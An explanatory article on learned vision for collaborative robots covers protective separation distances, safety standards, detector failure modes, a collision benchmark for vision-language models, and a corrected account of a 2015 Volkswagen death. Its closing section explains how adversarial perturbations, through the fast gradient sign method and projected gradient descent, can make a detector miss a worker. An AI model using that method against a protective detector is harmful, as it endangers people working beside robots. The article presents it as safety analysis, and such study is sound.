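# Interpretability and adversarial vulnerability of learned perception in human-robot collaboration

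## What does a collaborative robot use learned vision for, and what keeps people safe around it?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that works in a space it shares with people. Most cobots are single arms, small enough to bolt to a workbench, with a gripper or a tool at the end. Factories traditionally put robots behind fences and stopped them whenever someone went in, which ruled out automation for many jobs that need a person partway through. Removing the fence lets a firm combine the arm's precision and endurance with a person's ability to handle parts that aren't exactly where they should be. Something else then has to keep the arm from hurting anyone.

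Many cobots now use cameras, with a neural network to interpret the images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights using example data, so engineers don't write down what a screwdriver or a forearm looks like. Learned perception is the general term for software trained this way to turn sensor readings into descriptions of a scene, such as where a bolt or a person is.

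### Finding parts and finding people

Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a typical shared cell in a laboratory. A UR3, a small arm with a reach of half a metre, moves objects on a table while people walk around it. A depth camera mounted 3.45 m up points straight down and covers an area of 4.2 by 3.1 m. A neural network detects people's heads in each image, and a tracking program follows each head and predicts its position when the network fails to detect it. The arm runs at full speed while everyone is more than 1.55 m from its base, slows to half speed when someone comes closer than that, and stops when someone reaches 0.8 m.

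The camera in that cell protects people. A cobot can also use a camera to guide its task, for example to find a part in a bin and work out where the gripper should close. Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-2, 2025), the international safety standard for robot applications, gives vision systems as an example of the equipment that supports a robot's tool. The two uses can run on nearly the same network, but their errors have very different consequences. A guidance network that misses a part leaves the gripper closing on air and delays production by a few seconds, but if a protective network misses a person, the arm carries on at full speed. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on robots, counts coming too close to a person with a dangerous tool as a safety violation, but not a failed task or a stalled robot in itself.

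These uses are not fully separate. If a guidance network mistakes a gloved hand for a workpiece, it will send the gripper to the hand, and the person's safety then depends on protection that does not rely on the same network. *Towards Safe Multi-Level Human-Robot Interaction in Industrial Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot cell with two separate layers of protection. In the first, an overhead camera feeds a network that marks the joints of the human skeleton 30 times a second, and the arm pauses whenever one of those points falls within its range of motion. The second uses no camera. It monitors the torque in the joints near the arm's base and pauses the arm on unexpected contact.

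Learned vision can be used more cautiously in production cells. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, installed a learned camera system at two industrial partners, where a laser scanner was already protecting the workers. The camera only recorded where people stood over several shifts. The system used those records to propose a new size for the protective field, which a safety engineer reviewed. In one cell the safety distance shrank from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. An error in the camera system could lead to a bad proposal but could not make the cell less safe, and the companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. Even so, the researchers found no customers beyond those two.

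### The collaborative modes

A laser scanner can do the protective job, so the reason to give it to learned vision lies in how different forms of collaboration trade safety against speed. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the technical specification that engineers cite as ISO/TS 15066, describes four forms of collaboration.

In a *safety-rated monitored stop*, the robot works alone until a person enters its space. It then stops, and the control system checks that it stays still until the person leaves. *Hand guiding* lets a person move the arm using a device mounted on it. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the person and robot may move at the same time, while sensors measure the distance between them and the robot slows or stops as that distance shrinks. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury limits through soft surfaces, rounded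 edges, and control of the motors. It distinguishes quasi-static contact, such as the robot clamping a person's hand against a table, from transient contact, such as the robot pushing a person's upper arm aside.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed most of this material. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers the robot itself, lists three capabilities for collaborative applications: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The monitored stop is no longer on the list and is now a separate safety function called monitored standstill. The revision also avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only a whole application can count as collaborative. That seems right, since an arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it is holding a knife. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article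 by a member of the standards committee, the new editions became harmonised standards in the European Union on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. However, ISO still lists the 2016 specification as current.

Hand guiding and force limiting need no camera, but they are slow. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the collision forces and pressures of an arm set up to tighten screws on an engine block. The arm's top speed was 1.6 m/s, but to stay within the limits it could move at no more than 100 mm/s where it might clamp a hand and 50 mm/s where it might clamp a head. Distance monitoring lets an arm move faster when nobody is near, instead of always moving slowly in case a head is in the way.

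Ordinary distance sensors, however, react to anything that moves. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* that a robot with such sensors has to slow down for a driverless cart exactly as it would for a person. Recognising people, and better still their body parts, could reduce needless slowdowns. In Bricher and Müller's screwing task, a full cycle took 35.1 seconds at the constant safe speed, 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner and 22.8 seconds with the best learned method. These figures come from one person doing one task, with ten repetitions per method and no statistical test, and Bricher and Müller present the system as a feasibility study rather than as a certified safety device. The time savings are still a clear incentive to use learned recognition, but a system that is allowed to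 ignore carts will not protect a person it misclassifies as a cart.

### From pixels to boxes

A detector is a network that draws a box around each object in an image and gives each object a class and a confidence score. Its input is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

Most detectors are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The first filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine those responses over larger and larger areas to produce a coarse map in which each cell summarises the appearance of one region. Training sets all the weights by repeatedly running the network on images that people have marked with the right answer, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce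 that error. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues used half of their 21,222 overhead images for training and the rest for validation and testing.

The network computes candidate boxes from its map, each with a centre, width, height and a score for every class. Bricher and Müller divide current detectors into two families. Region-proposal detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out areas that probably contain an object, then classify them. Regression-based detectors such as SSD and YOLO find and classify objects in one pass, which usually makes them faster.

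A typical detector produces thousands of candidate boxes for each image, nearly all of them useless, and removes them in two simple steps. The first step applies a confidence threshold, discarding every box that scores below a chosen value. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards a worker who scores 0.48 just as it discards a patch of bare floor that scores 0.01. Lowering the threshold recovers some of these people but causes more false alarms, so the robot stops more often. The network computes these scores, but detections that score 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time.

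The second step removes duplicates, because a network usually fires several overlapping boxes at the same object. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with whatever remains. It measures overlap as the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Take two boxes 100 pixels wide and 200 high, one shifted 20 pixels to the side. They share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, an overlap of 0.67, so a limit of 0.5 deletes the weaker one. That is the intended result if both boxes show the same person. But if a second worker stands close behind the first, shifted by 30 pixels, the overlap is still 0.54, and the procedure deletes a real person. (Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip this step.)

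A box around a person in a flat image does not give their distance, so protective systems add depth, often from a camera that measures it for each pixel, and measure the distance to the person's nearest point. Vision models can also give finer outputs than a box. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to a body or body part, and pose estimation marks the joints.

### The protective separation distance

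Once a system knows where a person is, it needs a rule for how close is too close. ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The 2016 specification adds it up from six contributions:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the standard assumption when nothing measures the person's speed. The robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system needs 0.1 s to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop.

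| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
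| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.05 m |

The person's walking makes up more than half of the total. A designer can fix S once from worst-case values or, as Himmelsbach and colleagues explain, let the system recalculate it continuously from the actual speeds.

Slower vision requires a greater distance between the human and the robot, because both keep moving until the system reacts. The simplified formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* multiplies the sensor's delay by the sum of the two speeds. In the example, another 0.1 s of delay adds 0.1 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.26 m, increasing the required distance from 1.05 m to 1.31 m.

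Real delays can be much longer than that. Bricher and Müller measured the worst-case delay for each of four learned methods, from perception until the robot had slowed to a safe speed. A pose estimator took 305 milliseconds, a box detector 370, and the slowest method, which segments body parts, 812. At walking pace, a person covers between 0.49 m and 1.30 m in those times. A faster processor than the graphics card they used would shorten these delays. The slowest method was also the most accurate, with an estimated depth error of 0.15 m against 0.40 m for the box detector, so choosing a faster method may require a larger Z_d.

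The 0.8 m stopping zone in the overhead-camera cell looks optimistic compared with these measurements. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues calculated it using an average reaction time of 28.3 milliseconds. They left out C and also both position uncertainties, which they considered negligible. In their later reaction tests, timing starts only when the vision system reports that somebody has changed zone, so the results exclude the time the camera and network need. If the 28.3 milliseconds were measured the same way, 0.8 m is too short.

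The formula also has no term for a person the detector misses. Z_d covers error in the position of someone the system has detected. When the detector misses someone, the system has no position to compare with S, so the robot proceeds as if the space were empty.

### Performance level, PFH_D and category

A different standard, ISO 13849-1, covers how often a protective system may fail. It deals with safety functions, the parts of a control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when anyone comes closer than S. A safety function works only if every part of it works, from the sensor through the logic to the output that cuts or brakes the motion.

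The current edition, ISO (2023), grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect people, whether or not anyone is present. This edition shortens the abbreviation to PFH, a change that DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, describes as having no technical consequences.

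Collaborative applications commonly aim for PL d. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the range for PL d as a PFH_D of at least 10^-7 and below 10^-6. This means that, on average, there is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. The older robot standards required PL d for every safety function. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition instead sets a default level for each function, with PL d for the protective stop and PL c for the emergency stop, and lets designers depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment. The assessment covers how severe the injury could be, how often people face the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues used this kind of assessment to arrive at PL c for their small arm.

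A performance level depends on the design process, the software and the architecture as well as a low PFH_D. The standard sorts architectures into categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Category B requires sound basic engineering, and category 1 adds well-tried components, which under the standard cannot include complex ones. In category 2, the system must test itself often enough to catch faults. According to DGUV, the tests must detect at least 60% of dangerous faults and run either at least 100 times as often as the function is demanded or immediately on each demand. Category 3 requires that no single fault disable the function, which designers usually achieve with two channels that can each stop the machine. In category 4, even an accumulation of undetected faults must not disable the function.

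This scheme was developed for components that wear out or break. A detector can miss a person while every component works perfectly, and the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A detector's usual test scores are also far too coarse to estimate its PFH_D. On a video of 900 frames, the overhead-camera system correctly placed 91.5% of the people who were in the stopping zone. The remaining 8.5% cannot be converted directly into failures per hour, because a miss in one frame may not matter if the system detects the person in the next. But 900 frames are far too few to distinguish a system that fails once in a million hours from one that fails every day.

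### Interpretability, accidents and attacks

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how a model reaches its outputs. Someone with a detector's file can print every weight and still be unable to tell which combinations of clothing, posture and light would push a worker's score below the threshold, so secrecy is not the main obstacle. By contrast, an engineer can list the ways a relay fails, such as its contacts welding together or its coil breaking, and design against each one. The validation chapter of ISO 13849-1 relies on such fault lists, and nobody knows how to write a complete one for a neural network.

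A detector can fail by accident or because someone attacks it. Bricher and Müller found an accidental failure in their box detector, which missed the person entirely in certain poses. In an attack, someone chooses an input to make the model go wrong, such as an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose to produce a wrong output. Huang, Wang and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model's internals, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can observe only the model's inputs and outputs.

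The distinction between accidental and deliberate failures matters for any figure such as PFH_D, which is an average over the conditions in which a machine is used. Engineers can, at least in principle, estimate the rate of accidental failures by sampling those conditions, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that cause a failure. A detector that misses a person once in a million hours of ordinary work might miss the same person every time once somebody has found an input that causes the miss. IT security is outside the scope of ISO 13849-1, although the standard includes a warning that security can affect safety functions. The 2025 robot standards have added cybersecurity requirements.

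## How does learned perception fail when nobody is attacking it?

A detector can misread a scene without being attacked, for example when a worker crouches behind a trolley or wears a jacket unlike any in the training images. The controller then works correctly but moves the arm based on the detector's mistake. The table lists the main ways this happens and how each one affects the robot's motion.

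| Failure | What goes wrong | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No box for the person scores above the threshold | Carries on as if the space were empty |
| Misplaced box | The box cuts off an outstretched arm, or sits to one side of the person | Slows too late, because the measured distance is too long |
| Overconfidence | The network gives a wrong answer a high score | Acts on the error without extra caution |
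| Out-of-distribution input | The image is unlike the training data, so the output is unpredictable | Anything from a needless stop to full speed |
| Occlusion | An object, or the robot itself, hides all or part of the person | Ignores whatever the camera can't see |
| Delay | The result describes where the person was a few tenths of a second ago | Reacts to an old position |
| Calibration error | The software has the wrong position or angle for the camera | Keeps its distance from the wrong spot |

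An engineer can measure delay, box error and calibration error in advance, and lengthen the protective separation distance to cover them. Extra distance does not protect a person the detector never reports. With occlusion, a margin of an arm's length can cover a hidden hand, but detecting someone completely hidden behind a cabinet requires a second camera.

Overconfidence makes the other failures harder to catch. A classification network usually ends by converting its raw scores into numbers that add up to 1 across the classes it knows. It does the same for an out-of-distribution input, dividing the total among, say, "operator", "robot" and "background", because it has no class for things it has never seen. It can therefore give 0.97 to "background" for a worker in an unfamiliar protective suit, the same score it might give for bare floor.

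### The S2DeMa design

*Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes a camera-based protective system called S2DeMa ("safe sensing and decision making") in enough detail to trace most of these failures through it. The guidance comes from CSI:Cobot, a York and Sheffield project on cobot safety.

A camera above the cell films the robot and the operator. A network called Mask R-CNN finds both of them, draws a box and an outline around each, and gives each a class and a confidence score. The software converts the corners of the boxes from pixels to positions on the floor. It also measures how far the operator's box overlaps the robot's. It classes the situation as safe if there is no overlap, potentially dangerous if the overlap is 10 pixels or less, and dangerous if it is more. The system can then slow the robot or warn the operator.

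Wang and colleagues describe these thresholds as rather conservative, but they look lax for a moving robot. Ten pixels is a 2-by-5 patch in a 1920-by-1080 image, so the middle rating lasts only an instant. A bigger problem is that boxes that almost touch still count as safe. In the worked example of the protective separation distance, the robot had to start reacting at 1.05 m, whereas this rule lets the gap shrink to nothing first. The boxes add some margin by accident, because a rectangle around an arm that reaches out diagonally contains a lot of empty floor. That margin disappears when the arm is parallel to the edge of the image, so it depends on the robot's pose and not on the danger.

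The training data may also represent people poorly from the ceiling camera's angle. The team used 32,028 images, of which 29,028 came from a simulator. (Elsewhere the guidance gives the ratio of simulated to real images as 1:1, which doesn't fit those numbers.) Simulated images save much labelling work because the robot's position in each one is already known, but they show robots, not people. For people, the team used up to 2,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Most such photographs show people from roughly eye level, while a ceiling camera sees the top of the head and the shoulders. The operator the system is meant to detect may therefore be an out-of-distribution input. The guidance lists several measures of accuracy but gives no results for them, so the size of this problem is unknown.

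The team treated calibration more carefully. To place a box on the floor, the software needs the camera's position and angle relative to the robot. The team repeated the calibration five times and found a standard deviation of 5 cm in the resulting positions. They then widened each box by 5 cm for 68% confidence, 10 cm for 95% and 15 cm for 99.7%, the usual figures for one, two and three standard deviations of a bell curve.

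Widening the boxes is sensible, but the percentages are less certain than they look. Even if the errors follow a bell curve, with only five repetitions the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 14 cm. Repetition also can't reveal an error that all five calibrations share, such as a wrong measurement of the calibration pattern, or one that appears later when somebody knocks the camera.

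The most questionable rule in Wang and colleagues' design is that, to ensure safety, it discards every detection with a confidence score below 80%. This removes false boxes, which would only have slowed the robot unnecessarily. But if the network gives the operator a score of 79%, the system also deletes the operator's box, finds no overlap and rates the situation safe. A cautious designer would keep low-scoring boxes for people and slow the robot for them.

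The guidance acknowledges that the network may miss someone in a single image, and relies on later video frames to correct the miss. The widened boxes allow little time for that, because at 30 frames a second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm in three frames, more than the widest margin.

Wang and colleagues warn that nobody has yet certified the approach for industrial use, and that a cobot using it needs at least one other means of protection.

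### Do later frames recover a missed person?

How learned perception fails without an attack depends on why the detector misses a person. Suppose a detector processes 25 frames a second and misses a person in 1% of them. If the person stays in view for an hour, the detector misses them in 900 of 90,000 frames. Most of these misses are harmless, because the next frame arrives 0.04 s later and the person has moved only 6 cm. Five misses in a row are more serious, because the robot has no valid position for the person for 0.2 s, during which the person walks 32 cm.

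If every miss is independent of the others, like a roll of dice, the probability of five in a row is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-10

A run of five misses can start at any of the 90,000 frames in an hour, so the expected number is about 9 × 10^-6 per hour, or one in nearly 13 years of continuous operation. That is nine times the PL d limit of 10^-6 if every such gap counts as a dangerous failure. But requiring six misses instead of five would divide the rate by a hundred, so if misses are independent, a designer can reach almost any target by waiting for a few more frames.

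Now suppose one posture causes all the misses. The worker crouches to pick up parts for a total of 36 seconds each hour, and the detector misses every frame in which they crouch. The miss rate is still 1%, with the same 900 misses. But a run of five is now certain every hour, and the probability that any given stretch of five frames contains only misses is about 10^-2, a hundred million times the figure for independent misses. Waiting for a sixth frame makes almost no difference, because the worker is still crouching.

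Consecutive frames show the network nearly the same image, so its errors are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame, even before anyone has found a specific cause. An error caused by a garment would be worse than one caused by a posture, since people wear the same jacket all day. Poor light or an awkwardly placed shelf would have a similar effect.

Bricher and Müller's measurements show this kind of clustering. They put markers on one person, recorded the true positions with a motion-capture system, and took about 1,000 samples for each pose and distance. Their pose estimator failed to locate the right upper arm in 31% of samples when the person stood 2.5 m from the camera, but in none at 3 m. At 2.5 m, it also missed the left upper arm in 1% of samples and never missed the other eight body parts.

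The failure rate at 2.5 m, averaged over all ten body parts, is 3.2%. At that rate, five failures in a row have a probability of about 3 × 10^-8 if failures are independent. The right upper arm's rate of 31% gives 3 × 10^-3, nearly a hundred thousand times as much, and even this figure assumes that failures within the pose are independent.

The network did not cause every failure, because Bricher and Müller also counted cases where the depth camera returned an implausible distance. A system that misses an upper arm usually still detects the rest of the body, so it doesn't treat the space as empty. However, the arms are the parts most likely to be near the robot.

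Tracking software like that in the overhead-camera cell with the UR3 can bridge short gaps in detection, but it needs at least one detection to start. If the detector can't recognize someone in the posture or clothing they enter the cell with, the software never starts tracking them. Any statistical bound on the failure rate must also account for this dependence between frames, because an hour of video may contain 90,000 frames but only a handful of different situations.

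### Four ways to find a body

Bricher and Müller's comparison also shows what a designer gives up by choosing one kind of detector over another. For each method, the table gives the distance a person walks during the worst-case delay plus the error in the depth estimate. The last column gives the highest failure rate in any of their test conditions.

| Method | Worst delay | Walking distance | Depth error | Sum | Highest failure rate |
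|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 0.99 m | 7% (whole person) |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 1.23 m | 0% (whole person) |
| Pose estimation | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 0.69 m | 31% (one body part) |
| Outlines of body parts | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 1.45 m | 41% (one body part) |

Pose estimation was the method that most often failed to detect an arm. It had trouble whenever something partly hid a body part, and in several scenarios it put the arms in the wrong place. It still ranks best under the separation formula, with less than half the required distance of the slowest method, because the formula accounts for speed but not for missed arms.

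The body-outline method never lost the person. The box detector failed only when the person moved, missing them in 7% of samples when they lifted a box and in 7% when they walked from side to side 5.5 m away. The 41% for body-part outlines comes from a single condition, in which the person sat 5.5 m away with arms stretched out and the network repeatedly missed the left lower arm. It missed nothing in most other conditions.

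Distance from the camera matters for all four methods. Bricher and Müller found the depth camera reliable up to about 4 m, but at 6 m the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. They therefore based their error estimates only on measurements taken at closer range. This limit is reasonable, but the margin is valid only while the person stays within that range, so safe use depends on something enforcing it.

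Occlusion also affected the screwing task. The cycle time varied by 2.31 seconds with the box detector and 1.17 seconds with pose estimation, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the two outline methods. Bricher and Müller attribute this to the first two methods working poorly when something hid part of the body, which made the robot slow down. With only one person and one task, we can't tell how often such errors would instead let the robot move too fast.

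### The shortage of dangerous examples

More training data can fix failures that people already know about. If an engineer notices that a detector misses crouching workers, they can photograph more of them. Saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most affected an output, may help to find the cause. But the moments before a collision matter most for protection, and almost nobody has recordings of them to train on.

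In *LiHRA*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) compared eight existing datasets of people working with robots. Only two contained both intended contact, such as a handover, and accidental collisions. One of the two had no data on the robot's joints, and neither used the kind of 3D laser scanner the researchers wanted, so they staged collisions themselves. An actor took parts from a robot arm, polished boxes that it held out, or stood near it. In three of the six scenarios, the arm hit the actor, who had been told to behave as though each collision was an accident.

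The resulting dataset contains 4,431 laser scans, about seven minutes of recording. It is useful for development, but an actor who knows the arm is coming may not stand or flinch like someone who doesn't. The first real accident is still an out-of-distribution input for a network trained on such data.

### Can a general model judge a collision?

A vision-language model takes images and written questions as input and answers in text. Developers train these models on far more varied images than any robot laboratory could collect, so they might handle unusual scenes better than a small detector. Wang, Xu and Huang tested this in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (May 2026) with a benchmark called TouchSafeBench.

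The test clips come from 2,940 simulated episodes in which Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, shares a home with a virtual person. In half of the episodes the robot follows the person, and in the other half the two rearrange objects. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgment. Each of the two tasks has 450 clips, and each clip shows three moments, usually from several cameras. The first task is to say whether the robot is operating safely, touching a wall or furniture, or touching the person. The second is to predict whether either kind of collision will happen within roughly a second. Some of the safe clips are near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 m of the person without touching them.

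The study covered three then-current models. The scores below are for colour images from all four cameras. Macro-F1 combines the share of real events a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, averaged over the three possible answers. Random guessing would score about 33.

| | Current contact (macro-F1) | Early warning (macro-F1) | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
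| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

No other combination of cameras and image types beat 56.2 on the first task. On the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the best score, 51.2, with coloured depth images from the robot's arm and the person's head. Rewording the instructions made little difference.

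On average, the models recognised contact with the person in only 39% of the clips that showed it, and contact with furniture or walls in 21%. A protective monitor that misses about three in five collisions with people can't reliably protect them, even if it describes the room well. False alarms are also a problem, because people have a strong reason to switch off a monitor that stops the robot in three out of four harmless encounters. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained specifically for robotics, raised far fewer false alarms but was no better at telling the three situations apart.

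Wang and colleagues read through the models' written explanations and sorted the errors into seven types. Several led to missed collisions:

- The model dismissed a wall that filled the arm camera's view, on the ground that the robot's body was further back.
- It accepted that an object was extremely close but wouldn't call it contact without visible denting or displacement, which the cameras could rarely show.
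- It treated the three moments as unrelated snapshots and overlooked that the distance was shrinking.
- It answered "safe" by default unless contact was undeniable.

Other errors produced false alarms or the wrong kind of alarm. The most common mistake on near misses was to treat closeness as a collision, even when the person was standing still or outside the robot's path. Sometimes the person wasn't clearly visible, and the model inferred a collision from indirect signs. In the seventh type, the model misjudged distance or direction and so gave the wrong final answer, reporting a danger to the person when the robot was about to hit a table.

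The images are part of the difficulty. With only the arm and head cameras, the human expert scored 58.3 on current contact, against 50.9 for GPT-5.5. No camera showed the robot's whole body in this setup, and a light touch leaves no visible trace. Adding two cameras helped the expert far more than the models, but there was only one expert, who saw the two sets of clips in a fixed order and may have improved with practice.

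A simulation might also mislead the models because it looks artificial. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people, for which motion capture had measured the true distances. The recordings contained no collisions, so the model was asked whether the robot was within 1 m of the person wearing the camera. It was right in 52% of 50 clips, about the same as a coin toss, and raised a false alarm in 10 of 12 near misses.

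The model's final answers agreed with its own distance estimates in 49 of the 50 clips, so it was applying the rule correctly, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances. In 6 of the 20 frames where the robot was more than 2 m away, the model put it closer than 1 m. It did better, at 66%, when it had to predict an approach from images half a second apart, probably because the movement was easier to see.

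In that second test, the model also tended to report an approaching robot when the robot was out of view, although only 13 of the out-of-view clips had the robot far away. This is the opposite of what S2DeMa does with a person it can't confirm, and it is the better mistake for a protective system.

TouchSafeBench uses a walking robot in furnished homes rather than a factory cell. Its models judged distance from a few images, while most protective systems measure it with a depth camera or a scanner. The results cover three models from the first half of 2026, and later models may do better. Still, they are evidence against the idea that broad training alone enables a model to judge contact reliably.

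### The Volkswagen death of 2015

Evidence from real accidents would be more persuasive than any of these experiments, and the literature describes one death as a cobot failure. In *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, a survey of weaknesses in robots and autonomous vehicles, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) write that a malfunctioning cobot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant because its safety protocols failed. Their only source for this is a 2015 BBC report.

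News reports from the time describe a different accident. On 29 June 2015, a contractor in his early twenties was helping to install a robot on a new production line in Baunatal, near Kassel in Germany. According to The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015), the robot started up, grabbed him and pressed him against a metal slab. He died in hospital.

*Worker killed by robot at VW plant* (Kokalitcheva, 2015) reports that Volkswagen kept robots of this type in safety cages, and that the man was standing inside the cage to do the installation. A colleague outside the cage was unharmed. The plant also had lightweight robots that worked alongside people (cobots), but Volkswagen said this robot wasn't one of them.

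There is also no evidence that the robot malfunctioned. DW's *Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the company said the robot had no technical defect, and that its spokesman said human error was probably to blame. Volkswagen had an interest in saying so, and prosecutors were still considering charges. But EUROGIP's *Germany a man killed by a robot in a Volkswagen factory*, a note from a French body concerned with occupational risks, also found no sign of a malfunction.

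Neither Kokalitcheva nor DW mentions a camera or learned software. The known facts point to a familiar hazard of conventional robots, whose fences don't protect people who have to work inside them. The case offers no evidence about cobots or learned vision, and the survey is wrong to present it as a cobot accident.

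## Why can a small change to an image mislead a robot, and is unreadability the cause?

Tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a detector miss a worker, even one in an ordinary posture and familiar clothing, if an attacker works out which way to change each pixel. This calculation is nearly the same as the one used to train the network.

### From the loss to an altered image

The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures the error in the network's output during training. θ is the set of all the network's weights, x is the image (here with pixel values from 0 to 1) and y is the right answer. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the right class. It is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and about 3.0 when p is 0.05.

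Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇_x L, which has one entry for each pixel value and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker therefore brightens pixels with positive entries and darkens those with negative ones. Ordinary training software computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network. Computing them requires the weights, so this is a white-box attack, although the altered images often cause errors in other networks trained for the same task too.

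The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

Here x_adv is the altered image, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, the method changed an image classifier's answer for a photograph. On that classifier's scale, 0.007 is the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record. With a much larger ε of 0.25, another network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%, so a confidence threshold won't catch errors like these.

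One step is the best possible attack only if the loss rises in a straight line, and in a deep network it usually curves. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) )

In this formula, x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. If a step moves a pixel too far from its original value, the projection Π resets it to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection resets it to 0.53.

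The attacker can also restart from different random points within the allowed range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did this 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This helps explain why the method became a standard test. It also became the basis of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

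To attack a detector, an attacker can replace the loss with the score for "person" and lower that score until it falls below the confidence threshold.

### A readable model that still fails

Consider a much simpler model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is above zero. It takes an image of 10,000 pixels, and its weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Pixels with positive weights get darker and pixels with negative weights get brighter, so every change lowers the score:

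10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

In Goodfellow and colleagues' general form, changing each of n pixels by ε can shift the weighted sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays small.

A shift of 1.0 in the score can change whether a person is detected. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, a drop from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability of a person from 0.62 to 0.38, crossing a threshold of 0.5. If the score started at 3.0, the same shift would leave it at 2.0, a probability of 0.88, and the attacker would need to change each pixel by more than 0.03 to cross the threshold.

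Random noise of the same size barely changes this model's score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out. When the weights are all of similar size, the score typically moves by about 0.01, which is a hundredth of the deliberate shift. A system can therefore pass every test with camera noise and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise.

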